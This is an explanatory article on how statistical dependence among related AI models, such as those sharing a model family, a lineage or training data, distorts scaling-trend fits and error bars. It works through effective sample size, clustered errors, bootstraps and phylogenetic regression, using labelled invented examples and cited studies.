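# How much to trust scaling trends estimated from a few related AI models

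## What a scaling trend is and what sample it comes from

A scaling trend is a fitted relation between some measure of AI models and their size, release date, or training computation. The measure may be a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the rate of some behaviour, or the loss, which is a model's average error at predicting text. Developers use such trends to plan large training runs from small ones. Forecasters extend them to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and safety researchers use them to judge whether a behaviour such as deception becomes more common as models grow. These trends are often fitted to a few dozen models or fewer, many of which come from the same laboratory, learned from much the same text, or began as copies of the same earlier model. How much this weakens a trend depends on what one wants to learn from it.

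### Fitting the line

The best-known scaling trends concern loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is one half and 2.30 if it is one tenth. The loss is the average of these values over all the words in a test text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

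Language models' test losses follow simple power laws, as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed for the amount of training data. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss L and training compute C (the number of arithmetic operations in training), the usual form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute one spent. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the part above the floor shrinks. Moving the floor to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

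log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why a power law looks straight on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−α) wherever one starts, and halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, as Zhao and Ren (2026) derive in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*.

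Suppose a laboratory trains five models by one recipe and knows that the floor is 1.70. (The numbers are invented.)

| Training compute | Loss | Loss above floor | log₁₀ of compute | log₁₀ of loss above floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.70 | 2.00 | 18 | 0.301 |
| 10^19 | 3.15 | 1.45 | 19 | 0.161 |
| 10^20 | 2.68 | 0.98 | 20 | −0.009 |
| 10^21 | 2.42 | 0.72 | 21 | −0.143 |
| 10^22 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 22 | −0.301 |

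An ordinary least-squares fit to the last two columns gives a slope of −0.151. Multiplying compute by ten therefore reduces the loss above the floor to 71% of its previous value, and halving it takes about a hundred times the compute. The five points miss the line by about 2% on average. The standard error of the slope is 0.003, which is the typical miss in log units (0.0089) divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the compute values from their mean (√10). It estimates how much the slope would vary if the laboratory repeated the whole exercise with fresh, independent scatter. With only five points, the 95% interval runs from −0.160 to −0.142.

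One step beyond the data, at 10^23, the line gives a loss of 2.05, or 0.354 above the floor. This forecast is uncertain because the new model will have its own scatter and because any error in the slope shifts the forecast more the further it is from the middle of the data. Together, these give a 95% interval for the loss of about 2.02 to 2.09. The margin on the loss above the floor is about 10% at one step beyond the data and about 13% at three.

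All of this assumes that the line stays straight and that the floor is right. An analyst who forgot the floor and fitted the raw losses would get a slope of −0.057, little more than a third as steep as the true one, and the forecast two steps beyond the data would be below the lowest possible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily make exponents too small by more than a factor of two. Slopes also change from one range of scale to another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem.

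Real fits are rougher than the invented one. *M3* (2026), a paper about a model of trading in financial markets, fitted 20 losses from five model sizes and four amounts of data. One exponent came out at 0.379, with a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.510. The paper acknowledges that this interval leaves out chance variation between runs, which the researchers could not measure because they had only one loss for each combination. That variation can be considerable. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, cite differences in loss of up to 3.5% between models with the same architecture but different random starting points.

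### How models come to be related

The standard error above is valid only if the models' deviations from the line are independent, meaning that knowing how far one model falls from the line doesn't help you predict how far another will. AI models violate this condition in several ways.

The most obvious group of related models is the model family. Its members share the main parts of their training recipe and are usually made by one developer at several sizes. If the developer has found unusually good training text, every member of the family will probably score above the general trend by a similar amount.

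Models can also be made from other models. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data, or merge several models by averaging their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them. Quantization stores those numbers at lower precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. Distillation trains a new model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of an old one. A model's lineage is the record of which models it was made from, and on public platforms lineages can branch a great deal. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 for generating text, according to *Spanner* (2026). In an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 derivatives over five generations from a single IBM base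 model. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

Models can also be linked without any copying of parameters. Developers train on overlapping collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, and newer models learn partly from text that older models wrote. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as a reason not to treat any two language models as independent systems. Developers also try to score well on the same benchmarks and choose training data to suit them. Models released in the same year tend to share the methods current at the time.

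Models can resemble each other without sharing ancestry. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights (its parameters), not if it just uses the same architecture or code. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama-7B and found that they fall into six separate groups, each descended from a base model trained from scratch. The paper's tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B, a connection that isn't apparent from its name. Models with no known shared ancestry can also behave alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that accurate models from different companies tend to give the same wrong answers.

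Relatedness between models matters for a fitted line when their deviations from it are correlated. Two fine-tunes of one base model may differ so much that their deviations have little in common, while two models with separate origins may both score well above the line because they were tuned to the same benchmark. Agreement on individual answers is weaker evidence of correlated deviations than it seems, because two models of the same size and skill may agree for reasons that the trend already accounts for. Still, shared ancestry is a sensible first guess at which models' deviations will be correlated, and an analyst can sometimes look it up before seeing any scores.

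### Three questions for the same line

A scaling trend can be used to predict what the next model in a family will do, to describe what models in general do, or to estimate what scale causes. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) draw related distinctions in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* when they ask whether an estimate is reliable given a finite sample, whether it carries over to other training recipes, and whether it reflects a causal effect.

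Suppose one laboratory released ten models over four years, each larger than the last, and a straight line fits their benchmark scores. These models are a good sample for predicting the eleventh. The laboratory will probably choose data and engineer models in similar ways, so whatever makes the ten differ from other laboratories' models helps the forecast. The forecast also doesn't require knowing why the scores rose. If size and data quality rose together and continue to do so, the line will still predict the scores.

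As evidence about models in general, the ten models are close to a single observation of how one laboratory turns scale into scores. A small standard error doesn't change this, because it measures scatter around this laboratory's line, not how steep another laboratory's line would be. Choshen and colleagues collected more than 40 model families and found that the parameters of the fitted laws, including the exponents, often differ dramatically between families.

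The causal question is whether the tenth model would have scored as well if the laboratory had kept the recipe of its first model and changed only the scale. Comparing the ten models cannot settle this, because data, methods and size all changed together. Statisticians call such a change a confounder, which is something that affects both the predictor and the outcome and so produces an association that is not causal. König and colleagues stress the example of calendar time. Newer families reach a given benchmark score with much less compute, which may reflect better architecture, but developers also moved their training data closer to the benchmark tasks over the same years. Adding models from other laboratories would not remove the problem, since those models were developed over the same period. Training ten sizes side by side on one recipe would be a controlled experiment on scale, though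 the result might not hold for other recipes.

A recent case shows how easily the questions are confused. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a fit of two straight segments to loss against release date. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. This is good evidence about OpenAI's own progress, but it is only one case for the industry as a whole. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that released the numbers, argues for making loss comparable between developers. A plot against dates also cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Raschka asked for the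 same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be a first step towards separating them.

### Counting relatives as strangers

The most common mistake with related observations is to count each one as if it were independent, which biologists call pseudo-replication. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives the example of a researcher who takes three blood samples from each of ten patients and analyses them as 30 observations. The repeat samples show how much the measuring machine varies, but there are still only ten patients. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%. The same problem arises with public AI leaderboards, because many entries are fine-tunes, merges or quantizations of a small number of base models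 (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *AI Cartography*).

In the invented example, suppose somebody uploads two fine-tunes of each of the five models, and every fine-tune scores exactly the same as its parent. The analyst now has 15 points. The slope is still −0.151, but its standard error is half as large and its 95% interval is a third as wide, even though the fine-tunes add no information about scale.

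Popular families can also distort the trend line. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model), Qwen 2.5-7B. Fine-tuning and averaging leave the number of parameters unchanged, so most of these models would sit at the same point on the size axis and pull the line towards whatever is peculiar to Qwen. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, warns that pseudoreplication can lead researchers to apply a conclusion to the wrong population. For example, they might apply it to models in general when they have only studied the descendants of a few.

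### Where researchers disagree

Some scaling trends have accurately predicted the results of larger models, which is one argument for trusting them. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law to 221 training runs of at most 4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of 24 larger models with an average error of 1.34%; a curved fit cut that to 0.79%. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. These results are impressive, but they mostly show that trends can predict the next model in a family. Other measures are harder to forecast. When *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecast how often one model would solve benchmark problems, the forecasts were useful only if they drew on models within about a hundredfold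 of its compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes discrepancies between major scaling studies and cites a survey that found many published estimates hard to reproduce. A successful forecast also proves little if the data included a close relative of the target model. To avoid this problem, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) removed Llama-3-70B and everything derived from it from the data before predicting the score of Llama-3-70B's instruction-tuned version.

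Other researchers worry most about overstated precision. Hardy and colleagues argue that dependence among leaderboard entries makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the dominant model families. If they are right, many published error bars are too narrow, even where the slope is about correct. The remedy would be to treat each family as a single unit of evidence and to collect more families.

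A third view is that confounding matters more than either. König and colleagues call it a key threat to any study that compares published models, whereas small samples are a problem only for some research questions. Adding more model families would narrow the error bars but would not remove the confounding. An analyst also can't check for it using the scores alone, and needs either an experiment or outside knowledge of how the developers built their models.

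## What shared ancestry does to a fitted line

How much shared ancestry distorts an error bar depends on what the analyst is estimating. Ten models from one family provide little more information than two about the average score, but they can provide a lot about how the score changes with size if they cover a wide range of sizes. If families differ in how steeply they improve with size, though, adding models from the same few families hardly helps in estimating the overall trend.

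### The average of related models

Take n models whose scores scatter around an average that the analyst wants to know. Suppose that every deviation from this average has variance σ² and that any two deviations have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the sample average:

(σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)r]

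For independent models the bracket is 1. Otherwise the n models carry as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, credit the survey statisticians Kish and Cochran with the idea that positively correlated samples give less information than independent ones, and apply it to repeated answers from a single model. If the correlation between answers is 0.1, a thousand answers give about as much information as ten independent ones.

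As n grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of 1/r. Each model's deviation is the sum of a part that all the relatives share, with variance rσ², and a part specific to that model, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging over more relatives shrinks the second part towards zero but does not reduce the first. With a correlation of r = 0.6, the ceiling is 1.67, and two models are worth 1.25 independent ones, ten are worth 1.56 and a hundred are worth 1.66.

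With several families, the formula applies to each family separately. For example, a sample might have 40 models in four families of ten, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family and none between families. Each family then counts as 10/6.4 = 1.56 independent models, and the whole sample as 40/6.4 = 6.25. Using n = 40 and r = 0.6 in the formula would give 1.6, which is too low because it assumes that models from different families are also correlated at 0.6. Bay and Yearick note that the formula still works for unequal correlations if r is the average over all pairs. Only 180 of the 780 pairs here share a family, so the average correlation is 0.138, which again gives 6.25.

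Doubling every family to 20 members would raise the total only to 6.45, whereas adding one properly weighted model from a fifth family would raise it by 1.

Uneven family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. If the 40 models consist of one family of 25 and three families of 5, the effective sample size of a simple average drops to 3.7. The average family still has ten members, but *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives a correction for unequal groups that adds the variance of the group sizes, divided by their mean, to the average group size. Keeping one model from each family and discarding the other 36 would give a slightly larger effective sample size of 4.

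### Why a slope behaves differently

Let x be a model's log size minus the average log size, and let u be its score's deviation from the true line. The error in the least-squares slope is Σxu / Σx². A model that scores too high raises the fitted slope if it is larger than average and lowers it if it is smaller. When two related models both score too high, their effects on the slope add up if both are larger than average, and offset each other if one is larger and the other smaller.

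The variance of this error contains a term for each single model and a term for each pair of relatives. With families of equal size m, the pairs multiply the variance of the slope by

1 + (m − 1) · rx · re

Here re is the within-family correlation of the deviations, and rx is the within-family correlation of the sizes, which is the average of x₁x₂ over pairs of relatives divided by the average of x² over all models. Economists call the multiplier the Moulton factor. Cameron and Miller trace it to a 1981 paper by Kloek, with general results by Scott and Holt and by Greenwald. They treat it as an approximation for messier data. Moulton made it famous in 1990 with a regression of earnings on characteristics of American states. The deviations of people in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032, but the 49 states had an average of 387 people each, so the variance was 13 times what the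 usual formula gave.

For the 40 models in four families, with re = 0.6, everything depends on how the sizes are arranged:

| How the families cover the sizes | rx | Variance multiplied by | Independent models with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each family has one size only | 1 | 6.4 | 6.25 |
| Families cover different but overlapping ranges | 0.5 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Size varies independently of family | 0 | 1 | 40 |
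| Every family covers the same sizes | −1/9 | 0.4 | 100 |

In the second row, 55% of the variation in size lies between families, and the true standard error is 1.9 times the one a standard regression program estimates. Public collections of models often look like this because some developers specialise in small models and others in large ones.

In the last row, dependence makes the slope estimate more precise. If every family has the same ten sizes, a family with unusually good training data sits above the line at every size, which shifts the family upwards without tilting it. Only the 40% of the variance that is specific to each model can disturb the slope, so the 40 related models give as precise a slope as 100 unrelated ones. Cameron and Miller note more generally that variance grows if the two correlations have the same sign, which they call "the usual situation". An analyst who ignores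 the families here will report a standard error about 1.6 times the correct size, because the ordinary formula counts the shifts between families as noise.

The copied models in the previous section are an extreme case. Each of the five models had two exact copies, so m = 3 and both correlations are 1. The factor is therefore 3, and the 15 points carry as much information as 5 independent points.

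Simulation results are close to what the formula predicts. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) generated a thousand datasets for each scenario, with ten groups per dataset and both within-group correlations set to 0.5. They then tested the true slope at the 5% level, ignoring the groups. A sound test would reject the true slope in about 5% of datasets, but this one rejected it in 11% when each group had 2 members, 27% with 10, 49% with 30 and 68% with 100. The Moulton factor implies 8%, 28%, 50% and 70%. With 30 members per group, the rate rose to 77% when the predictor took a single value in each group and fell to 5% when it varied independently of the groups.

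### When families have different slopes

All of this assumes that families differ in level but share one slope, which is doubtful for AI models because Choshen and colleagues found varying exponents.

Suppose the true slopes of different families scatter around a general average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if an analyst knew the slopes of four randomly drawn families exactly, their average would have a standard error of 0.1/√4 = 0.05. The analyst also has to estimate the scatter from the same four slopes, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 (from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96, giving an interval of about ±0.16.

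For example, four families with slopes of 0.18, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.42 have an average of 0.30 and an interval from 0.14 to 0.46. This calculation uses a method of Ibragimov and Müller, which estimates each family separately and then treats the estimates as the data. According to Cameron and Miller, if each group is large and the estimates are independent, the method works with very few groups and is conservative at the 5% level.

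More models per family don't narrow this interval much. Suppose each of the four families has ten models spread evenly over three orders of magnitude in size, and individual models' scores scatter around their family's line with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who fits a separate level for each family but one common slope will report a standard error of about 0.022, when the true standard error is 0.053. With a hundred models per family, the reported error falls to 0.007, but the true one is still 0.050. Dependence within families no longer helps, even though every family covers the same sizes, because a steep family falls below the common line at small sizes and rises above it at large ones. Its deviations therefore increase with size and don't cancel.

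Adding families narrows the interval. With the same spread of 0.1, it is about ±0.90 for two families, ±0.25 for three, ±0.16 for four, ±0.07 for ten and ±0.05 for twenty.

These intervals are for the average slope across all families of the kind sampled. An interval for the slope of one new family must be wider, because that family's slope will differ from the average. In the four-family example, it extends about 0.36 either side of the estimate and includes zero. To predict the next member of a family already in the sample, one can use that family's own slope, and the spread among the other families matters little.

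### Slopes within and between families

A fitted line can also have the wrong slope, not just the wrong error bar. Here are nine invented models from three families:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, newest | 1, 3.2, 10 | 60, 65, 70 | 65 |
| B | 10, 32, 100 | 50, 55, 60 | 55 |
| C, oldest | 100, 320, 1,000 | 40, 45, 50 | 45 |

The within-family slope is +10 points per tenfold increase in parameters in every family. The between-family slope, fitted to the three family averages, is −10, because the developers of the newer families got better results from smaller models. An ordinary fit to all nine models gives −6. Someone who saw only this line would conclude that scale makes models worse, although it improves them in every family. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

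The slope of the ordinary fit is a weighted average of the within-family and between-family slopes. The weights are the shares of the variation in size that lie within and between families, here 20% and 80%, so the slope is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. The ordinary fit can also have the right sign but understate the within-family slope. If all three families had the same average score, the between-family slope would be zero and the ordinary fit would give 2 instead of 10. The problem disappears if every family covers the same sizes, because then no variation in size lies between families.

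Which slope to report depends on the question. The within-family slope is closer to what a developer would gain by scaling up a fixed recipe. It is not necessarily causal, since a developer may train the small models in a family differently, for instance by distilling them from a larger one. The between-family slope describes how families of larger models on the market compare with families of smaller ones. A buyer may want to know this, but the slope mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else that differs between developers.

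### Methods that allow for families

The simplest remedy is to give each family its own intercept, called a family fixed effect. This is equivalent to subtracting each family's average size and average score before fitting the line. For the nine models, it gives the within-family slope of 10. Cameron and Miller explain that economists like fixed effects because they remove any confounder that is constant within a group. They therefore remove the bias that arises when one developer uses better data for all its models, but not the bias that arises when it uses better data only for its largest ones.

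Family fixed effects discard families with only one model and all information from comparing family averages. They also assume that every family has the same slope. If the slopes differ, the estimate is a weighted average of them, with the most weight on families that have many models and a wide range of sizes.

Fixed effects do not always remove the correlation between related models. Cameron and Miller give the example of pupils grouped in classrooms within schools, where an intercept for each school leaves pupils in the same classroom correlated. Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint can likewise resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of their family, a branching pattern that phylogenetic regression can represent. An intercept for each family also does not remove deviations that build up from one release to the next. Cameron and Miller cite a regression of earnings on hours worked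 in which the correct standard error was four times the default one, even with an intercept for every person.

An analyst who expects families to differ in steepness can use random slopes. The equation for a model in family f becomes

score = (a + a_f) + (b + b_f) · x + e

where b is the average slope and b_f is the family's departure from it. The method treats the departures as draws from one distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread. Each family's estimated slope is then a compromise between its own data and the average of all families. In the example with ten models per family, the family's own data get a weight of 90%. A family with only two models, half an order of magnitude apart, would get 11%, so its estimate would be nearly the general average. This is a sensible way to use families of very different sizes, including those too small to analyse alone.

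Random effects, however, rest on stronger assumptions. Their standard errors are right only if the assumed pattern of correlation is right, which Cameron and Miller call a very strong condition. They also require that a family's departures from the overall line be unrelated to the sizes of its models. The nine invented models violate this requirement because the families with larger models have lower levels, and a model with random intercepts would put the slope somewhere between −6 and 10. An analyst can avoid this problem by giving separate slopes to two predictors, the family's average size and the model's distance from that average. The spread of the slopes across families is harder to estimate well. If four families yield a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.06 to 0.37.

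The cluster bootstrap assumes less about correlation within a family, because it resamples whole families and so preserves whatever correlation exists inside them. The analyst draws as many families as the sample contains, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the line, repeats the process a few hundred times and uses the standard deviation of the slopes as the standard error. Cameron and Miller consider 400 repetitions more than enough in most settings. The method still assumes that families are independent of one another and that the sample has enough of them to represent the population of families.

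Four families are too few for a reliable bootstrap. Each family is missing from 32% of the resamples, and only 9% contain all four. For the slopes 0.18, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.42, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.044, while the correct formula gives 0.050. Multiplying the bootstrap figure by 1.96 then gives an interval of ±0.09, little more than half the correct width. Cameron and Miller also advise plotting a histogram of the bootstrapped slopes. Two separate humps may mean that the result depends on whether one unusual group is in the resample.

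A more direct method is leave-one-family-out, in which the analyst refits the line once without each family and sees how far the slope moves. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study 15 algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text. They resampled their 16 families of datasets 10,000 times. The algorithms belonged to only six families, too few for a reliable bootstrap, so the researchers left out each algorithm family in turn. Their main result, that the algorithms do worse on people who often disagree with others, held whichever family they left out.

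Leaving out one family at a time can make the average slope look more certain than it is. With the four slopes above, this gives averages of 0.34, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.26, which look close together only because any two of the fits share most of their data. The standard error is the square root of (G − 1)/G times the sum of these averages' squared distances from their mean, where G is the number of families. It comes to 0.05, the same as before. A more demanding test is to predict the slope of each omitted family from the other three. The typical error is then 0.12, which is a fair indication of how well the sample would predict the slope of a new family.

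### Too few families

Another common tool is the cluster-robust standard error. For each family, the analyst multiplies every model's deviation from the fitted line by its x, adds up the products and squares the total. The sum of these squares over all families, divided by (Σx²)², estimates the variance of the slope. This estimate allows for any pattern of correlation inside a family, but it contains only as many independent terms as there are families. Cameron and Miller describe two problems when there are few families. First, least squares chooses the line that minimizes the squared deviations, so they tend to be smaller than the true errors, and the formula underestimates the variance. Second, even after correcting for this, the estimated variance is so noisy that the usual multipliers give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

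Cameron and colleagues measured the consequences. Each group had 30 members and both within-group correlations were 0.5. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which a test at the 5% level rejected the true slope:

| Number of groups | Ignoring groups | Cluster-robust | Cluster bootstrap | Wild cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 48 | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| 20 | 49 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
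| 30 | 47 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

With five groups, the standard correction removes about half the false positives but still leaves four times as many as it should. Most comparisons of AI models cover three to ten families, the range where these methods do worst. Analysts can reduce false positives further by taking the critical value from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of groups minus one. Cameron and Miller call this the minimum and warn that it usually still leaves too many false positives.

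The wild cluster bootstrap, the method in the last column, keeps every group in every resample. The analyst first fits a line with its slope fixed at the value being tested and records how far each data point deviates from it. For each group, the analyst flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its deviations. The analyst then adds the deviations back to the fitted values, refits the line with the slope free to vary, and divides the difference between the new slope and the tested value by the new slope's cluster-robust standard error. Repeating the coin flips and refitting many times shows how large this ratio tends to be when the tested value is true.

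The results for five groups are impressive, but the method tosses one coin per group, so G groups can produce only 2^(G−1) different ratios, ignoring sign. Five groups give 16, so if the real data yield a more extreme ratio than any of them, the analyst learns only that the p-value is below 1/16, or 0.0625. With four families the limit is 1/8, and no result can reach the 5% level. Cameron and Miller recommend a version with six possible multipliers instead of two when there are fewer than ten groups.

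Later work has been more cautious. *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* found in simulations that existing bootstrap methods and cluster-robust errors perform poorly with fewer than eleven groups. *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters* gives conditions under which a variant of the test is valid with few groups, but its theory requires many observations in each group, and a family of five or ten models provides far fewer. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, still warns that cluster-robust methods can be seriously unreliable when the variances must be estimated from data.

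There is no agreed minimum number of families. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean fewer than 20 groups or fewer than 50, and that the threshold is higher if the groups are unequal. In one set of simulations with ten groups, the false alarm rate rose from about 12% to 18% when half the groups had 10 members and half had 50. They also describe an effective number of groups, which falls when some groups influence the slope much more than others. In a study of wages and the risk of injury at work, the effective number for 211 industries was only 19. A leaderboard with 50 families, most of its entries descended from Llama or Qwen, could also have an effective number far below its count.

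### Two studies of AI models

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows how much a single model family can change an estimate. The probes in this study measure a model's internal activity and are meant to detect whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Noël asked how reliably their scores distinguish between models. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between models, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.80.

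With seven models from three families, the coefficient for comparing models across families with a single prompt was 0.00002. Noël then added three models from a fourth family, SmolLM2, and the coefficient rose to 0.640. The first figure means that the scores provide no information about how models from different families compare, while the second would look publishable.

Noël rejects the higher figure. SmolLM2 is the only family in the sample whose models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion. The analysis therefore attributed a difference in level to family that size could explain. The estimated share of variance due to family rose from zero, the lowest possible value, to 21.5%, while the coefficient for comparing models within a family changed little, from 0.232 to 0.297. The nine invented models had the same problem, but here it is also difficult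 to estimate the spread between families from only three, one of which (Gemma 2) had a single member. I would not put much trust in 0.00002 either, since a variance estimate of zero from three families is weak evidence that families don't differ.

Clustering made a smaller difference in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had one model reply to a forum post and a second model reply to the first, and counted how often the second hedged its claims. One analysis covered many thousands of exchanges but only five distinct pairings of models. Resampling whole pairings instead of single exchanges made the 95% intervals about 1.5 times as wide, which corresponds to a variance about 2.25 times as large. The true factor may be higher, because the cluster bootstrap tends to give intervals that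 are too narrow with only five groups.

The same study's results make it unclear which models belong in one group. It defines families by provider, such as Llama or Qwen, but some of the largest differences arose within a family. One model built on Llama 3.1-8B hedged in 34% of its replies when its partner was a copy of itself, but in 16% when the partner was a differently trained model on the same Llama base. That gap was larger than any difference in hedging that Zhang and colleagues found between families in a controlled comparison of four. An analyst who clusters by provider may therefore group models whose deviations have little in common. Clustering by exact recipe instead would treat two models with the same base as independent, though their deviations may still be correlated.

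## Phylogenetic regression, the biologists' correction

Species are related to one another much as AI models are, and biologists have worked for four decades on the statistical problems this causes. Their standard correction, phylogenetic regression, uses the tree of descent (the phylogeny) to calculate how strongly each pair of species' deviations from the trend line should be correlated, then fits the line to account for those correlations. Unlike an intercept for each family, it can represent families within families. The analyst has to supply the tree and assume something about how traits change along its branches.

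### Two groups of twenty species

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, illustrated the problem with an invented worst case. Forty species form two groups of twenty close relatives. Two traits change randomly and independently along every branch of the tree. The ancestors of the two groups happened to drift apart in both traits, so a plot of the species shows two separate clouds. An ordinary regression on the 40 points finds a significant slope (p < 0.05), although neither cloud has a significant trend of its own. The slope comes from the gap between the clouds, which act as two points, and a line can always be drawn through two points. Felsenstein reckoned that the plot contains closer to 3 independent points than 40.

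Two obvious remedies fail. A rank correlation assumes less about the shape of the data but still comes close to significance (p < 0.065). Sampling species at random doesn't help either. If two species each give rise to a hundred near-identical descendants, a random sample of 50 from the 200 still contains effectively only two independent observations.

Felsenstein allows one exception, for traits that adapt almost instantly to present conditions. Ancestry leaves no effect on such traits, so comparisons across species need no correction for it. The AI equivalent would be a score that depended on a model's size and on nothing else that related models share.

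### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution is to analyse differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. He assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, which means many small random steps, equally likely to go up or down. After a branch of length v, the total change has a mean of zero and a variance proportional to v. Branch length therefore represents expected change, not necessarily time. Two sister species inherit the same starting value, so the difference between them depends only on changes after they split and is independent of changes elsewhere on the tree.

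The calculation works from the tips of the tree towards the root:

1. Take two adjacent tips with branches of length v₁ and v₂, and subtract one tip's values from the other's. This difference is a contrast, with a variance proportional to v₁ + v₂.
2. Replace the pair with their common ancestor. Its estimated value is the average of the two, weighted by 1/v₁ and 1/v₂.
3. Lengthen the branch below the ancestor by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), because its value is only an estimate.
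4. Repeat until one tip is left. A tree with n tips gives n − 1 contrasts.

The analyst then divides each contrast by the square root of its variance and fits a line through the origin. The line has to pass through the origin because the direction of subtraction is arbitrary, and reversing it flips the sign of both differences.

As an example, suppose there are four invented AI models, each described by its log size and score. Family A contains A1 (0, 50) and A2 (1, 52), and family B contains B1 (2, 70) and B2 (3, 72). The tree has a branch of length 0.8 from the root to each family and a final branch of length 0.2 to each model.

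| Contrast | Difference in log size | Difference in score | Variance | Slope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 − A1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 2 | 35% |
| B2 − B1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 2 | 35% |
| Family B − family A | 2 | 20 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 10 | 31% |

In the last row, step 3 has lengthened each family's branch from 0.8 to 0.9. A contrast's weight is proportional to its squared difference in size divided by its variance. The weighted average of the three slopes is 4.46.

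An ordinary regression on the same four models gives 8.4, because it puts 80% of the weight on the comparison between families. A regression with a separate intercept for each family puts no weight on that comparison and gives 2. The contrasts fall in between, at 4.46. If the same slope holds within and between families, 4.46 is the most precise combined estimate. But if size adds 2 points per tenfold increase and family B also had better training data, 4.46 is neither the effect of size nor the difference between the families. We can't tell from the tree which situation applies.

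The compromise also depends on the branches that the analyst assumed. In this table the distance from root to tip stays at 1:

| Final branches | Correlation between relatives | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.74 |

If the final branches are short, closely related models should hardly differ except through size. The small differences within families then become very informative, and the estimated slope approaches 2.

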